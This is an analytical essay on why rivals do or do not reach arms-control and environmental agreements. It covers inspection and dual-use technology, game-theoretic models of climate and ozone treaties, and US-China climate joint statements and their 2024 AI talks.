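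Their best comparison is from the Cold War, when the same two rivals failed to reach agreements and later succeeded. A proposed freeze on strategic missiles failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I agreement followed once satellites had improved. The first INF talks stalled in the early 1980s because both sides feared what inspectors would see. Before the 1987 treaty, the Americans devised a sensor to place at the exit of a Soviet factory, which could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were resisting inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence. In the terms of the example, the sensor lowered *k*, which the Politburo had already discovered was lower than the army claimed.

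These three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't show that fear of inspection caused 40 per cent of all arming. Fearon would attribute much of the same Cold War spending to bargaining. Coe and Vaynman reply to similar arguments that even a government determined to have superiority should prefer a treaty that grants it, because that is cheaper. This assumes the two sides could agree on what superiority was worth, and Dulles's memorandum suggests that in 1955 they could not. Fear of inspection and disagreement over terms were probably both obstacles. Satellites made SALT possible, and the negotiators then spent more than two years arguing over numbers.

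A further assumption is that a state that detects cheating will respond. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group hostile to most arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to do so because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If a state responds to only half of the violations it finds, the average penalty for being caught is much smaller, and the probability of detection needed to deter cheating in the example doubles to 0.4. The Krasnoyarsk radar is a partial counterexample to the paper's claim, because Washington objected to the radar for years but stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout.

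Coe and Vaynman suggest handing inspection to a neutral body that reports only whether a state has complied. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something like this for civilian nuclear material. This arrangement works only if the inspected state believes that nobody has infiltrated the inspectors, which Iraq had good reason to doubt.

### Technology with civilian uses

Interwar governments had trouble limiting aircraft partly because airlines flew them too. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that whether states can agree to limit a technology depends on how this overlap affects the information each side needs and the information it has to give away. The overlap does not by itself prevent agreement, since states have signed limits on nuclear reactors, rockets and ships, all of which have civilian versions.

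"Dual Use Deception" (2023) compares technologies on two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors need closer and more frequent access to have the same chance of detecting a violation. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's economy and armed forces. If it is everywhere, inspectors have to visit many companies and bases, and each visit exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty.

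An agreement can more easily survive a technology that is hard to tell apart from its civilian versions, or one that is spread through the civilian economy, than one that is both. A battleship is easy to recognise and has no civilian equivalent, so the interwar navies needed no inspectors. Plants that enrich uranium can serve power stations or bombs, but they are large, few in number and slow to produce anything, so inspectors can watch them without inspecting the rest of the economy. Germ weapons present both difficulties because vaccine makers, hospitals and universities all use similar equipment. AI may be as hard, since armies and offices can run the same models on the same chips.

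Civilian use of a technology can even help arms control. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making bomb material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Turning it into bombs is a purely military activity, but it is harder to monitor because a small team could do it at any of many bases and pass off the tests as work on ordinary explosives. They use this to explain the 2015 agreement with Iran, which gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and enrichment plants but did not provide for routine monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a loophole. But access to the bases would have given the United States a list of targets, so Iran would probably have refused any deal that required it.

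States could avoid having to tell military and civilian uses of a technology apart by banning both. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers might have prohibited all motor vehicles, so that any truck would have been a violation. No government would have accepted such a ban. The more a technology contributes to economic growth, the less practical it is to ban it entirely, and the dispute shifts from inspection to development goals.

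### Does ideology matter?

None of these theories depends on what the rivals believe. Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and security, think this is correct because, in their view, states agree when it suits their interests, whatever their principles. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, describes Cold War arms control partly as a joint effort to contain challenges to American and Soviet dominance, which both governments feared might lead to war between them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits that description well. John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that governments have usually sought disarmament, stability and advantage over their rival at the same time, and that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the ABM Treaty.

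Mark Haas took the opposite side in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* (2005). He argued that leaders judge the threat from another state largely by how far its ruling ideas are from their own. They fear that a rival ideology will inspire revolt at home, expect conflict with those who hold it, and misread their signals. In the 1930s, many British Conservatives resisted an alliance with the Soviet Union against Germany because they feared communism. In the late 1980s, by his account, American leaders came to see Moscow as less dangerous as Gorbachev adopted more liberal ideas, before Soviet military power had declined much.

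China's history fits poorly with his ideological account. China and the Soviet Union, both communist, fought on their border in 1969, and within three years Mao was receiving Nixon in Beijing. The two parties' quarrels over doctrine since the 1950s could explain the split, but they less easily explain why Mao found an American president easier to deal with than the Soviet leaders.

Statistical studies partly support Haas. Brett Ashley Leeds (1999) found that pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies cooperated more readily than mixed pairs. Brian Lai and Dan Reiter (2000) studied alliances between 1816 and 1992 and found that states with similar governments were more likely to ally, but only after 1945. Neither result is about arms limits, which states on close terms have little need for. Other researchers measure political distance by how differently two states vote in the United Nations.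 Those votes reflect interests as well as beliefs, so a link between voting and treaties cannot show whether interests or beliefs explain the treaties.

The sceptics at the National Institute for Public Policy combine both views. They think it naive to expect opponents with hostile aims to limit the weapons those aims require. They cite the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in 1992 that arms control is possible only between states that hardly need it. Soviet conduct under the Biological Weapons Convention supports their position. But Japan and the United States kept to naval limits for more than a decade while each planned for war with the other, and the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers in 1972, during the Vietnam War.

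The INF Treaty is the best single test of these theories because each offers an explanation for it. Haas would credit the change in Soviet ideas, and Coe and Vaynman credit safer inspections. Vaynman's book offers a third explanation, that enemies often reach agreement when political upheaval makes them less sure of each other. A government that is 90 per cent certain its rival will cheat does not bother to negotiate, but if a new leader lowers that to 50 per cent, an agreement with strict inspections becomes worth the risk. When Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel in September 1987, three months before the signing, they were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate.

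Ideology alone can't easily explain that meeting, since the Americans went ahead without being convinced that Moscow had changed. Yet the Soviet side could hardly have admitted inspectors without Gorbachev's belief in greater openness, so ideas mattered through their effect on secrecy. Coe and Vaynman similarly expect that rivals with open societies should reach agreements more easily, because outsiders can already learn so much about them. Nobody has yet tested this properly. Openness is also distinct from ideology, since the Soviet Union was still a one-party communist state when American inspectors arrived in 1988.

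## 1990–2022: Theories of why some environmental treaties succeed

Two enemies that limit their missiles can watch each other and retaliate if the other cheats, but protecting the atmosphere takes dozens of countries, each tempted to free ride. From the early 1990s, economists and political scientists tried to explain why some environmental treaties succeed despite this temptation, often by comparing the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols.

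### Why large coalitions fall apart

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett concluded that a treaty can do little when many countries share a natural resource and no outside authority can enforce a bargain. He reached this conclusion both in a model where countries decide once whether to join a treaty and in one where they interact repeatedly.

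A simplified version shows why. Each of *N* countries can cut its pollution at a cost of *c*, and each cut gives a benefit of *b* to every country, including the one that makes it. If *c* is more than *b* but less than *N* times *b*, a country loses by cutting alone, although the world gains. Suppose there are 100 countries, *b* is 1 and *c* is 2.5.

If *k* countries sign a treaty and all of them cut, each member gains *k* − 2.5. Two members would each lose 0.5, so they would not cut. Three would each gain 0.5. If one of the three left, the other two would stop cutting and the one that left would get nothing, so all three stay. A fourth country would gain 1.5 by joining but already gains 3 by staying out, so the treaty stops at three members. If all 100 countries cut, each would gain 97.5, for a total of 9,750. The three-member treaty produces a gain of 292.5 across all countries, which is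 3 per cent of that total.

The 100 countries could agree that everyone will stop cutting if anyone leaves, much as two rivals can threaten to race forever. But if one left, the other 99 would each get 96.5 by continuing to cut and nothing by stopping. They would want to forgive the country that left, and every country knows this in advance. Barrett's repeated model rules out threats that the countries making them would rather renegotiate than carry out.

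When cuts are more expensive, the treaty is larger but countries gain less from it. If *c* is 89.5, the stable treaty has 90 members, but each still gains only 0.5, and even full cooperation would give each country only 10.5. Barrett's fuller analysis found the same pattern, with large treaties forming only when cooperation was little better than no cooperation.

All the countries in this example are identical, whereas real governments differ in what they gain from a treaty. The countries also have only one possible bargain, so they cannot hold out for better terms as Fearon's states do. Even so, anyone who thinks shared danger is enough to produce cooperation has to explain why the fourth country would not stay out.

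### How trade penalties change the result

Every country belongs to the ozone treaty, and Barrett gave much of the credit to its trade measures. If members in the example restrict trade with outsiders, and each outsider loses 0.05 for every member, an outsider facing *k* members now gets 0.95*k*. If it joins, it gets *k* + 1 − 2.5, or *k* − 1.5, so joining is better once *k* is above 30.

| Countries already in the treaty | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining |
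|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.85 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 19 | 18.5 |
| 30 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 40 | 38 | 38.5 |
| 99 | 94.05 | 97.5 |

Once more than 30 countries have joined, each remaining country does better by joining, and once all 100 have joined, none gains by leaving. But the three-member treaty is also still stable. The penalty makes the problem resemble a stag hunt, in which countries mainly need to be confident that enough others will join. A treaty can help by taking effect only once it has enough members, as the Montreal Protocol did.

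In the example, members lose nothing by imposing the penalty, but in practice a country that stops buying from an outsider also loses something. If it would lose a lot, the outsider may not believe the threat. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett warned that trade restrictions strong enough to support a climate treaty might not be credible or legitimate. Only some goods contain CFCs, but almost everything a country exports takes energy to make. Even the ozone treaty's members found it impractical to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them.

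Barrett recommended splitting the climate problem into separate but linked agreements, for example on individual gases. Governments later did this for HFCs with the Kigali Amendment. Nobody has yet found an equally convenient way to limit carbon dioxide.

### What each treaty was worth to the United States

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a simpler explanation in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol but not the Kyoto Protocol because only Montreal's expected benefits to the country exceeded its costs. He compared ozone estimates from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which Barrett had used in his book *Environment and Statecraft*, with Kyoto estimates from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The table gives benefits and costs to the United States only, in billions of dollars (1985 dollars for ozone and 1990 dollars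 for Kyoto).

| | Montreal Protocol | Same ozone cuts by the US alone | Kyoto Protocol | Same climate cuts by the US alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | About 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net gain | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

Most of the ozone benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The agency expected more than five million Americans to die of it by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if CFCs were halved. American cuts alone would have saved little ozone in the long run, because other countries' use was growing. The agency projected a 50 per cent loss of ozone by 2100 with no controls and 49 per cent if only the United States acted. But acting alone would have delayed the damage, reducing the loss in 2050 from 15.7 to 10.4 per cent, and on these figures the delay was worth far more than $21 billion.

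For Kyoto, Nordhaus and Boyer assumed that industrial countries could trade emission allowances with one another. The American cost rose to $852 billion without trading and fell to $91 billion with worldwide trading. The benefits were small because Nordhaus and Boyer expected the protocol to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. The protocol did not limit emissions from China or India, and gases already in the air would continue to cause warming. They also expected climate change to harm the United States less than most countries.

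Other estimates of Kyoto's cost varied widely. The Clinton administration once estimated that it would add $70 to $110 a year to a family's energy bill, while an industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household. Sunstein called the second figure wildly inflated, but it received wide publicity. His argument concerns what American decision-makers believed at the time, and he did not claim that any one estimate was right.

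In the earlier model's terms, the ozone figures put the American *c* below the American *b*, so the United States had no reason to free ride. Barrett (1999) had listed ozone protection among problems whose basic form resembles a prisoner's dilemma, whereas Sunstein denied that it was one. Whether it was one depends on the country. China and India expected to pay more than they would gain, and skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, so both countries needed side payments.

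#### Objections to the figures

Sunstein's estimates of benefits depend heavily on the discount rate, which determines how much weight future harm is given today. At 2 per cent a year, damage worth $1 million in 100 years counts as about $138,000 now, and at 5 per cent as about $7,600. The ozone study used a lower rate than Nordhaus and Boyer did, so the difference between the two treaties' estimated benefits is larger than it would be at a common rate. Many economists also thought that Nordhaus and Boyer had underestimated the risk of abrupt or catastrophic warming.

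A purely national calculation also leaves out harm to foreigners. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated Kyoto's worldwide benefit at $96 billion, eight times the American share. But the estimated worldwide cost was at least $217 billion, so Kyoto would still have cost more than it was worth. For ozone, Sunstein calculated a worldwide net gain of about $900 billion. These objections therefore do more to support a stronger climate treaty than to defend Kyoto. Sunstein largely agreed, and Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012) quotes him as saying that the benefits of a "sensible agreement" on greenhouse gases would greatly outweigh its costs.

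The lawyer Daniel Magraw replied to Sunstein in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*. According to the editors' summary in a 2008 reprint of Sunstein's article, Magraw thought the comparison played down important differences between the two problems and doubted that cost–benefit analysis was reliable.

It is also unclear how much the figures influenced anyone. Sunstein has good evidence for ozone, because a participant in the Reagan administration's debate described a study by the president's economic advisers as a "major break". But if policy had been based on the figures alone, the United States should have halved its use of CFCs without waiting for a treaty, since the agency's figures showed benefits worth 65 times the cost. It did not, probably in part because American manufacturers feared foreign competitors who faced no such limits. Nordhaus and Boyer published their estimates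 for Kyoto in 2000, three years after the Senate's 95–0 vote. Sunstein's answer is that senators already had a rough sense that the treaty would cost a lot and achieve little, which is plausible but much harder to test.

### Experts, interests and ratification

Other scholars thought governments first had to learn what their interests were. In *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas credited the ozone treaty to an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who agree about what causes a problem and what should be done, and whom governments accept as authorities. In his account, atmospheric scientists and officials in the American government and the United Nations Environment Programme shared a view of the ozone problem and its solution, and brought it into the negotiations.

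This helps to explain why governments acted before the science was settled, but it explains less well why they disagreed. Experts can persuade governments that a danger is real, but reducing it still costs money. British scientists discovered the ozone hole, yet the British government resisted deep cuts. Sunstein points out that CFC exports earned Britain a lot of foreign currency and that Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers, had great influence in London. Climate scientists have also had a large, well-organised body to advise governments since 1988, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but have not achieved comparable cuts.

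In *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994), Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta predicted a country's position from how badly the pollution would harm it and how much cutting the pollution would cost.

| | Cheap to cut | Expensive to cut |
|---|---|---|
| Country is badly exposed | "Pusher": demands strict limits | "Intermediate": torn between the two |
| Country is little exposed | "Bystander": has no strong view | "Dragger": resists limits |

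They found reasonable support for this in the ozone talks and in the negotiations for the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, which limited sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. Their explanation also accounts for why the United States pushed for action on ozone while Britain stalled, and why the two swapped places on climate. This reversal puzzled many observers, and each country's costs can explain it in a way that its general attitude to the environment cannot. Imperial Chemical Industries later saw a market for CFC substitutes, and by 1990 Britain and the rest of the European Community were calling for a complete phase-out. Exposure to harm explains less of the disagreement over ozone, since northern Europeans are about as vulnerable to skin cancer as most Americans.

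A table of national interests treats each country as a single decision-maker. Robert Putnam argued in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) that negotiators play two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with the people at home who must approve the result. He called the set of agreements that could win approval in a country its "win-set". A treaty is possible only if the win-sets of all the necessary countries overlap.

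Suppose a climate treaty could require developing countries to do anything from nothing (0) to as much as rich ones (10). If the US Senate will ratify only a treaty at 4 or above, and China's leaders will accept nothing above 2, no treaty is acceptable to both, however skilled their diplomats are. Having a small win-set, meaning a narrow range of treaties it would ratify, can also help a country. An American negotiator can say, truthfully or not, that the Senate will reject anything below 4, to press the other side to give way. At Kyoto the other side did not give way, and Clinton signed a protocol that he could not get ratified. Putnam called this "involuntary defection", in which a government breaks its word because it loses the vote at home.

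Putnam's account fits the American record on climate well and makes sense of the care American lawyers took in Paris over "shall" and "should". But a win-set is hard to measure before the vote, and it does not explain why senators set their limits where they did. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's two factors help explain those limits.

### Does good compliance mean a good treaty?

Most countries keep most of their treaty promises. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in the 1990s that countries usually break treaties because the rules are vague or because they lack money and skill, so helping them works better than punishing them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance may be high because treaties require so little.

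They measured a treaty's "depth" by how much it changes what countries would otherwise have done. A shallow treaty needs no enforcement, because countries gain little by breaking it. A deeper treaty is a greater burden to obey, which makes cheating more tempting, so it needs stronger penalties. The fact that countries obey treaties that have no penalties therefore does not show that deeper treaties can do without them.

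Kyoto illustrates their point. By 1997 Russia's emissions had already fallen to about 70 per cent of its target, and Germany had cut its emissions by 10 per cent, more than the European Community's overall target of 8 per cent. Sunstein, looking at emissions in 2003, thought that most members of the European Union would miss their targets. Yet Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part in the first round had complied, nine of them by buying allowances, although world emissions kept rising.

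The ozone treaty is a harder case for Downs and his colleagues. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that many countries had cut CFCs before the treaty required it and by more than it required, which suggests that its first targets were shallow. Sunstein notes, though, that some of those countries may have cut early because they knew the limits were coming. The later complete ban was certainly deep for China and India. The members' gentle handling of breaches is what the Chayeses would recommend, but the treaty also included trade restrictions and allowed money to be withheld. The record is therefore consistent with both views and does not show that help would have worked without the threat of penalties.

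### Experiments with a dangerous threshold

Barrett and another economist, Astrid Dannenberg, tested whether the fear of a catastrophe could substitute for a penalty. For *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), they had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play a game for real money in groups of ten. Each player had 20 chips to keep or contribute. Ten were worth €0.10 each if kept, and the other ten €1 each. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost a large sum. Before deciding, players could propose a target for the group and pledge an amount, but the pledges were not binding.

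Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied the loss, which was either €15 or an unknown amount between €10 and €20.

With a known threshold, ten players can reach 150 by giving 15 chips each, which costs each player €6. If the other nine have given their share, the tenth avoids a €15 loss by paying €6, so nobody gains by cheating and the group is in a stag hunt. If the threshold is unknown, each extra chip above 100 reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 with the ordinary payment. Giving up one of the more valuable chips would bring the ten players €2 in total but costs its owner €1, so a selfish player keeps it and the group is back in a prisoner's dilemma.

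The students behaved much as this reasoning suggests. Most groups with a known threshold reached it, whether or not they knew the exact size of the loss. When the threshold was unknown, contributions fell so far short that catastrophe was certain or nearly certain for almost every group. Players in these groups often proposed a demanding target, pledged less and then gave less still. In a second set of experiments in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds, and cooperation recovered only when the players knew almost exactly where the threshold was.

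Governments have behaved similarly over the 2°C limit, which they jointly endorsed but did not plan for. But 2°C is a political target within a wide range of scientific estimates, and nobody can say the exact temperature at which an ice sheet will collapse. The ozone talks are a smaller parallel. According to Sunstein, American negotiators in 1985 emphasised a new theory that ozone might collapse suddenly, and European officials dismissed this as "scare-mongering". The Europeans also had commercial reasons to dismiss it.

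Unlike governments, the students in the experiments all had the same wealth and faced the same loss, and no industry lobbied them against contributing. Governments also agreed on ozone without knowing of any threshold, so cooperation does not require a known one. The experiments are better evidence about why people fail to cooperate to prevent a catastrophe they know would be severe when they don't know where its threshold lies.

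### Counting which treaties worked

A few famous treaties can support almost any theory. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to combine all the statistical evidence. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine, providing 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

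Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but Hoffman and colleagues found no significant overall effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security. Some outcomes worsened. For example, countries that joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child tended to have more child labour afterwards. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties to gain diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

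Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. Enforcement meant that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Rules on complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This fits Barrett's theory and the argument about deep treaties, and it is discouraging for the Paris Agreement, which relies mostly on transparency. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the review's published plan, had already listed enforcement and the number of countries as comparisons to make, so the team did not pick them after seeing the results.

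But the method has serious limits. The review covered only treaties with more than two parties, so its finding on security does not apply to SALT, the INF Treaty or New START. It could also include only treaties that someone had studied statistically, usually by comparing countries that joined with countries that did not. That comparison is impossible once every country has joined, as with the ozone treaty.

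To combine different studies, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 has the same Z-statistic as an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1. A high score can therefore mean a large effect or a precise estimate, and precise estimates are more likely for trade because economists have a great deal of data on it. Results also change with the statistical method. Early studies found that the Helsinki Protocol had not reduced sulphur dioxide, but newer ones found that it led to sizeable cuts.

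The countries that join a treaty also differ from those that stay out in ways that researchers cannot always measure, so a treaty can appear to have effects it did not cause. In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) reran 94 statistical models from 16 studies and found that belonging to the World Trade Organization or its predecessor had a "significant" effect on 34 per cent of outcomes that had little or nothing to do with trade policy. A convention on trade in endangered species, which they expected to have little effect, produced false results about as often. Some of the apparent success of trade treaties may have the same cause. Countries that accept penalties may likewise have intended to comply anyway, so the result on enforcement suggests, but does not prove, that adding penalties to a weak treaty would make it work.

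Treaties from smaller negotiating forums also seemed to do better. Mathieu Poirier, who co-wrote the review, told Nautilus that their members might already think alike or feel more accountable to one another. This result is weak evidence of how much of a worldwide problem a small treaty can solve. A researcher who compared members with outsiders would rate Barrett's three-country treaty a complete success, since all three members cut their pollution and none of the other 97 countries did.

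## 2013–2024: Joint statements by the United States and China on climate and military AI

The United States and China together emit more than two fifths of the world's carbon dioxide. From 2013 to 2024 their leaders and envoys issued a series of joint statements on climate, and near the end of that period they added a few sentences on artificial intelligence. None of these statements was a treaty. The US Senate never voted on them, neither government could punish the other for breaking its commitments, and a new president could drop them at once. They are therefore a useful test of how much two rivals can achieve through announcements alone.

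### Two targets in one announcement

Presidents Obama and Xi began with HFCs, the refrigerants that the Kigali Amendment now limits. In June 2013, at the Sunnylands estate in California, they agreed to work together on reducing these gases, and they agreed again that September in St Petersburg. Until then, China had resisted dealing with HFCs under the ozone treaty. The 2016 amendment needed this change of position, because a producer as large as China could have made any limit pointless by staying out.

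On 12 November 2014, in Beijing, the two presidents jointly announced national targets. The full text is in the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014). The United States intended to cut its greenhouse gas emissions 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended to reach a peak in its carbon dioxide emissions around 2030 and to get about 20 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. It had never before agreed to a peak. Mitch McConnell, the incoming Senate majority leader, called the plan unrealistic.

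Outsiders could easily check the American target, because it had a base year, a percentage and a deadline. China's target set a date for peak emissions but no level, as the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, noted in *The China-U.S. Climate Agreement*. Several models at the time projected a peak of around 10 billion tonnes a year. By 2024 China was emitting about 12 billion, counting cement, so it could keep its promise and still emit roughly a fifth more than projected. The date is also hard to check, because nobody can confirm a peak until some years after it happens.

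The United States missed its target. Gaffney and King (2026), in *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025*, estimated that emissions rose by 2.4 per cent in 2025 and ended the year 18 per cent below their 2005 level. To reach even the lower target figure of 26 per cent, emissions would have had to be about a tenth lower.

China may meet its own target early. Its emissions have been roughly flat since a high point in March 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (2026). Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months*, estimated that they fell by 0.3 per cent in 2025. They rose by 2 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and fell again in the second, so March 2024 may not have been the final peak.

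### What the 2014 announcement caused

China looks like the better partner when the targets are compared with the results, but this comparison is little help in judging whether the announcement changed anything. Both governments had mostly announced what they already planned. The Obama administration said in its fact sheet, *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*, that it could reach the American target under existing law. It also expected China's emissions to peak before 2030 because of economic reforms, measures against air pollution and Xi's energy policy, all of which China had its own reasons to pursue.

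The American target was still demanding. It meant roughly doubling the pace of cuts after 2020, from 1.2 per cent a year to between 2.3 and 2.8 per cent, and WRI thought this would take additional measures. The most important measure under way was the Clean Power Plan, which Obama's officials had proposed five months before the Beijing announcement. It would have cut emissions from power stations to 30 per cent below the 2005 level by 2030. The Supreme Court blocked the plan in 2016 and the first Trump administration repealed it. Power station emissions had still fallen by more than 30 per cent by 2019, mostly because gas and renewable energy had become cheap enough to replace coal.

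So the policy behind the promise never took effect, its goal for power stations was met a decade early, and the United States as a whole still missed the target. It is hard to see much influence from a joint announcement in that record. China's emissions plateau has similar causes. Its factories made solar panels cheap for commercial reasons, and Carbon Brief attributes part of the recent weakness in emissions to a slump in construction, which was not a climate policy.

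The announcement had far more effect on other governments. Obama and Xi added the phrase "in light of different national circumstances" to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, and the Paris Agreement later repeated it. The wording let both governments sign without settling their disagreement. American officials could read it to mean that China's duties would grow as China became richer, while Chinese officials could point out that the principle remained and that China's circumstances were still those of a developing country.

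In *Understanding the U.S.-China Climate Declaration*, Wang and Woodroofe (2021) call this and two later joint statements of the Obama years instrumental in securing the Paris Agreement and then in bringing it into force. The claim about entry into force is easier to support. The agreement needed ratification by at least 55 countries producing at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions. The United States and China, which together accounted for about 38 per cent, both joined on 3 September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later. The Kyoto Protocol had taken more than seven years from adoption to take effect. Because the two countries joined together, neither president had to commit his country first.

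The joint statements' part in securing the Paris Agreement is harder to prove, because governments had already decided in Durban to negotiate an agreement that applied to every country. But the Copenhagen conference had gone badly, with the United States and China still arguing on the last day. Obama and Xi settled the division of duties a year before Paris, which removed the dispute that had done the most damage at Copenhagen and Kyoto.

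### The envoys' statements and the break of 2022

President Trump let the cooperation lapse. President Biden revived it in 2021 through his climate envoy, John Kerry, who negotiated with the Chinese envoy Xie Zhenhua. After two days of talks in Shanghai, they released their first text, the *U.S.-China Joint Statement Addressing the Climate Crisis* (U.S. Department of State, 2021). The two countries issued the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021) that November and the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023) two years later.

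| Statement | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, April 2021 | Long-term strategies for net-zero emissions before the Glasgow conference | Both countries published one |
| Shanghai, April 2021 | Both to carry out the Kigali cuts in HFCs | China joined the amendment in 2021 and the United States in 2022 |
| Glasgow, November 2021 | A Chinese plan on methane before the conference of November 2022 | China published it a year late, with no national target for cutting methane |
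| Glasgow, November 2021 | China to reduce coal use during its 2026–2030 plan | Too early to judge |
| Glasgow, November 2021 | A working group on climate action in the 2020s | It started work only after the Sunnylands statement |
| Sunnylands, November 2023 | Targets for 2035 covering all greenhouse gases | Both submitted one, and the United States then left the Paris Agreement |
| Sunnylands, November 2023 | At least five large carbon-capture projects in each country by 2030 | Not yet due |

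Several of these promises repeated earlier ones. In *The US-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s*, the research group E3G found no new commitment on coal, since Xi had already promised in April to reduce China's coal use from 2026. China had also said before the conference that it would stop building coal power stations abroad, as the law firm Linklaters noted in *US and China issue joint statement on enhanced climate action*. The main exception was the promised plan to act on methane, since China's earlier targets had dealt mainly with carbon dioxide.

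Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. China claims the island and treats visits by senior American politicians as support for its independence. China responded on 5 August with eight reprisals, listed in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate.

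The suspension is close to a natural experiment, because it stopped the talks without changing either country's own policies. Eleven days later, Biden signed the largest package of climate spending in American history. In September, the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27, while the two governments were not discussing climate. China installed more solar panels in 2023 than the United States had in total. If the talks had been driving emissions cuts, some of this progress should have slowed.

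Work that needed both governments did suffer. The Glasgow declaration had provided for joint research and a meeting on how to measure and reduce methane, but CSIS's *What the Sunnylands Statement Means for U.S.-China Climate Cooperation* reports that work on the declaration made little progress because of the wider dispute. Biden and Xi agreed in Bali in November 2022 to resume the talks. In February 2023 a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, which undid much of the progress, according to Semafor's *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation*. Kerry did not visit Beijing until July.

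The Sunnylands promise about 2035 targets is the one most likely to have changed Chinese behaviour. China's previous targets had covered only carbon dioxide and had allowed emissions to grow. In 2025 it set a target of cutting all greenhouse gas emissions across the economy by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. Other governments had pressed for the same thing, so the change was not due to Kerry alone. The two envoys had also agreed that the targets would reflect the Paris temperature goals, but few analysts thought a 10 per cent cut was consistent with those goals.

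Biden's government set a 2035 target of cutting American emissions to 61 to 66 per cent below their 2005 level. StratNews Global's *U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions Jump 2.4% Despite Climate Targets* reports that it did so at the end of 2024, after Trump had won the election. The research firm Rhodium Group projects a cut of 26 to 35 per cent by 2035. In Beijing, the United States had promised a cut of at least 26 per cent by 2025, so at the low end of the projection it would meet that minimum ten years late.

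### One meeting in Geneva

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023, the day after their envoys published the Sunnylands statement. Most of the results restored what Beijing had cut off the year before, including the military talks, but the item on AI was new. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems through talks between the two governments. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this modest and noted that the Chinese account was even vaguer. Because the leaders had promised only to talk, outsiders could easily check whether they kept the promise.

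The two governments kept their commitment to hold talks on AI once, when officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and the Chinese from the foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and four bodies responsible for technology and planning. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry, although military use of AI was the most obvious danger the two countries posed to each other.

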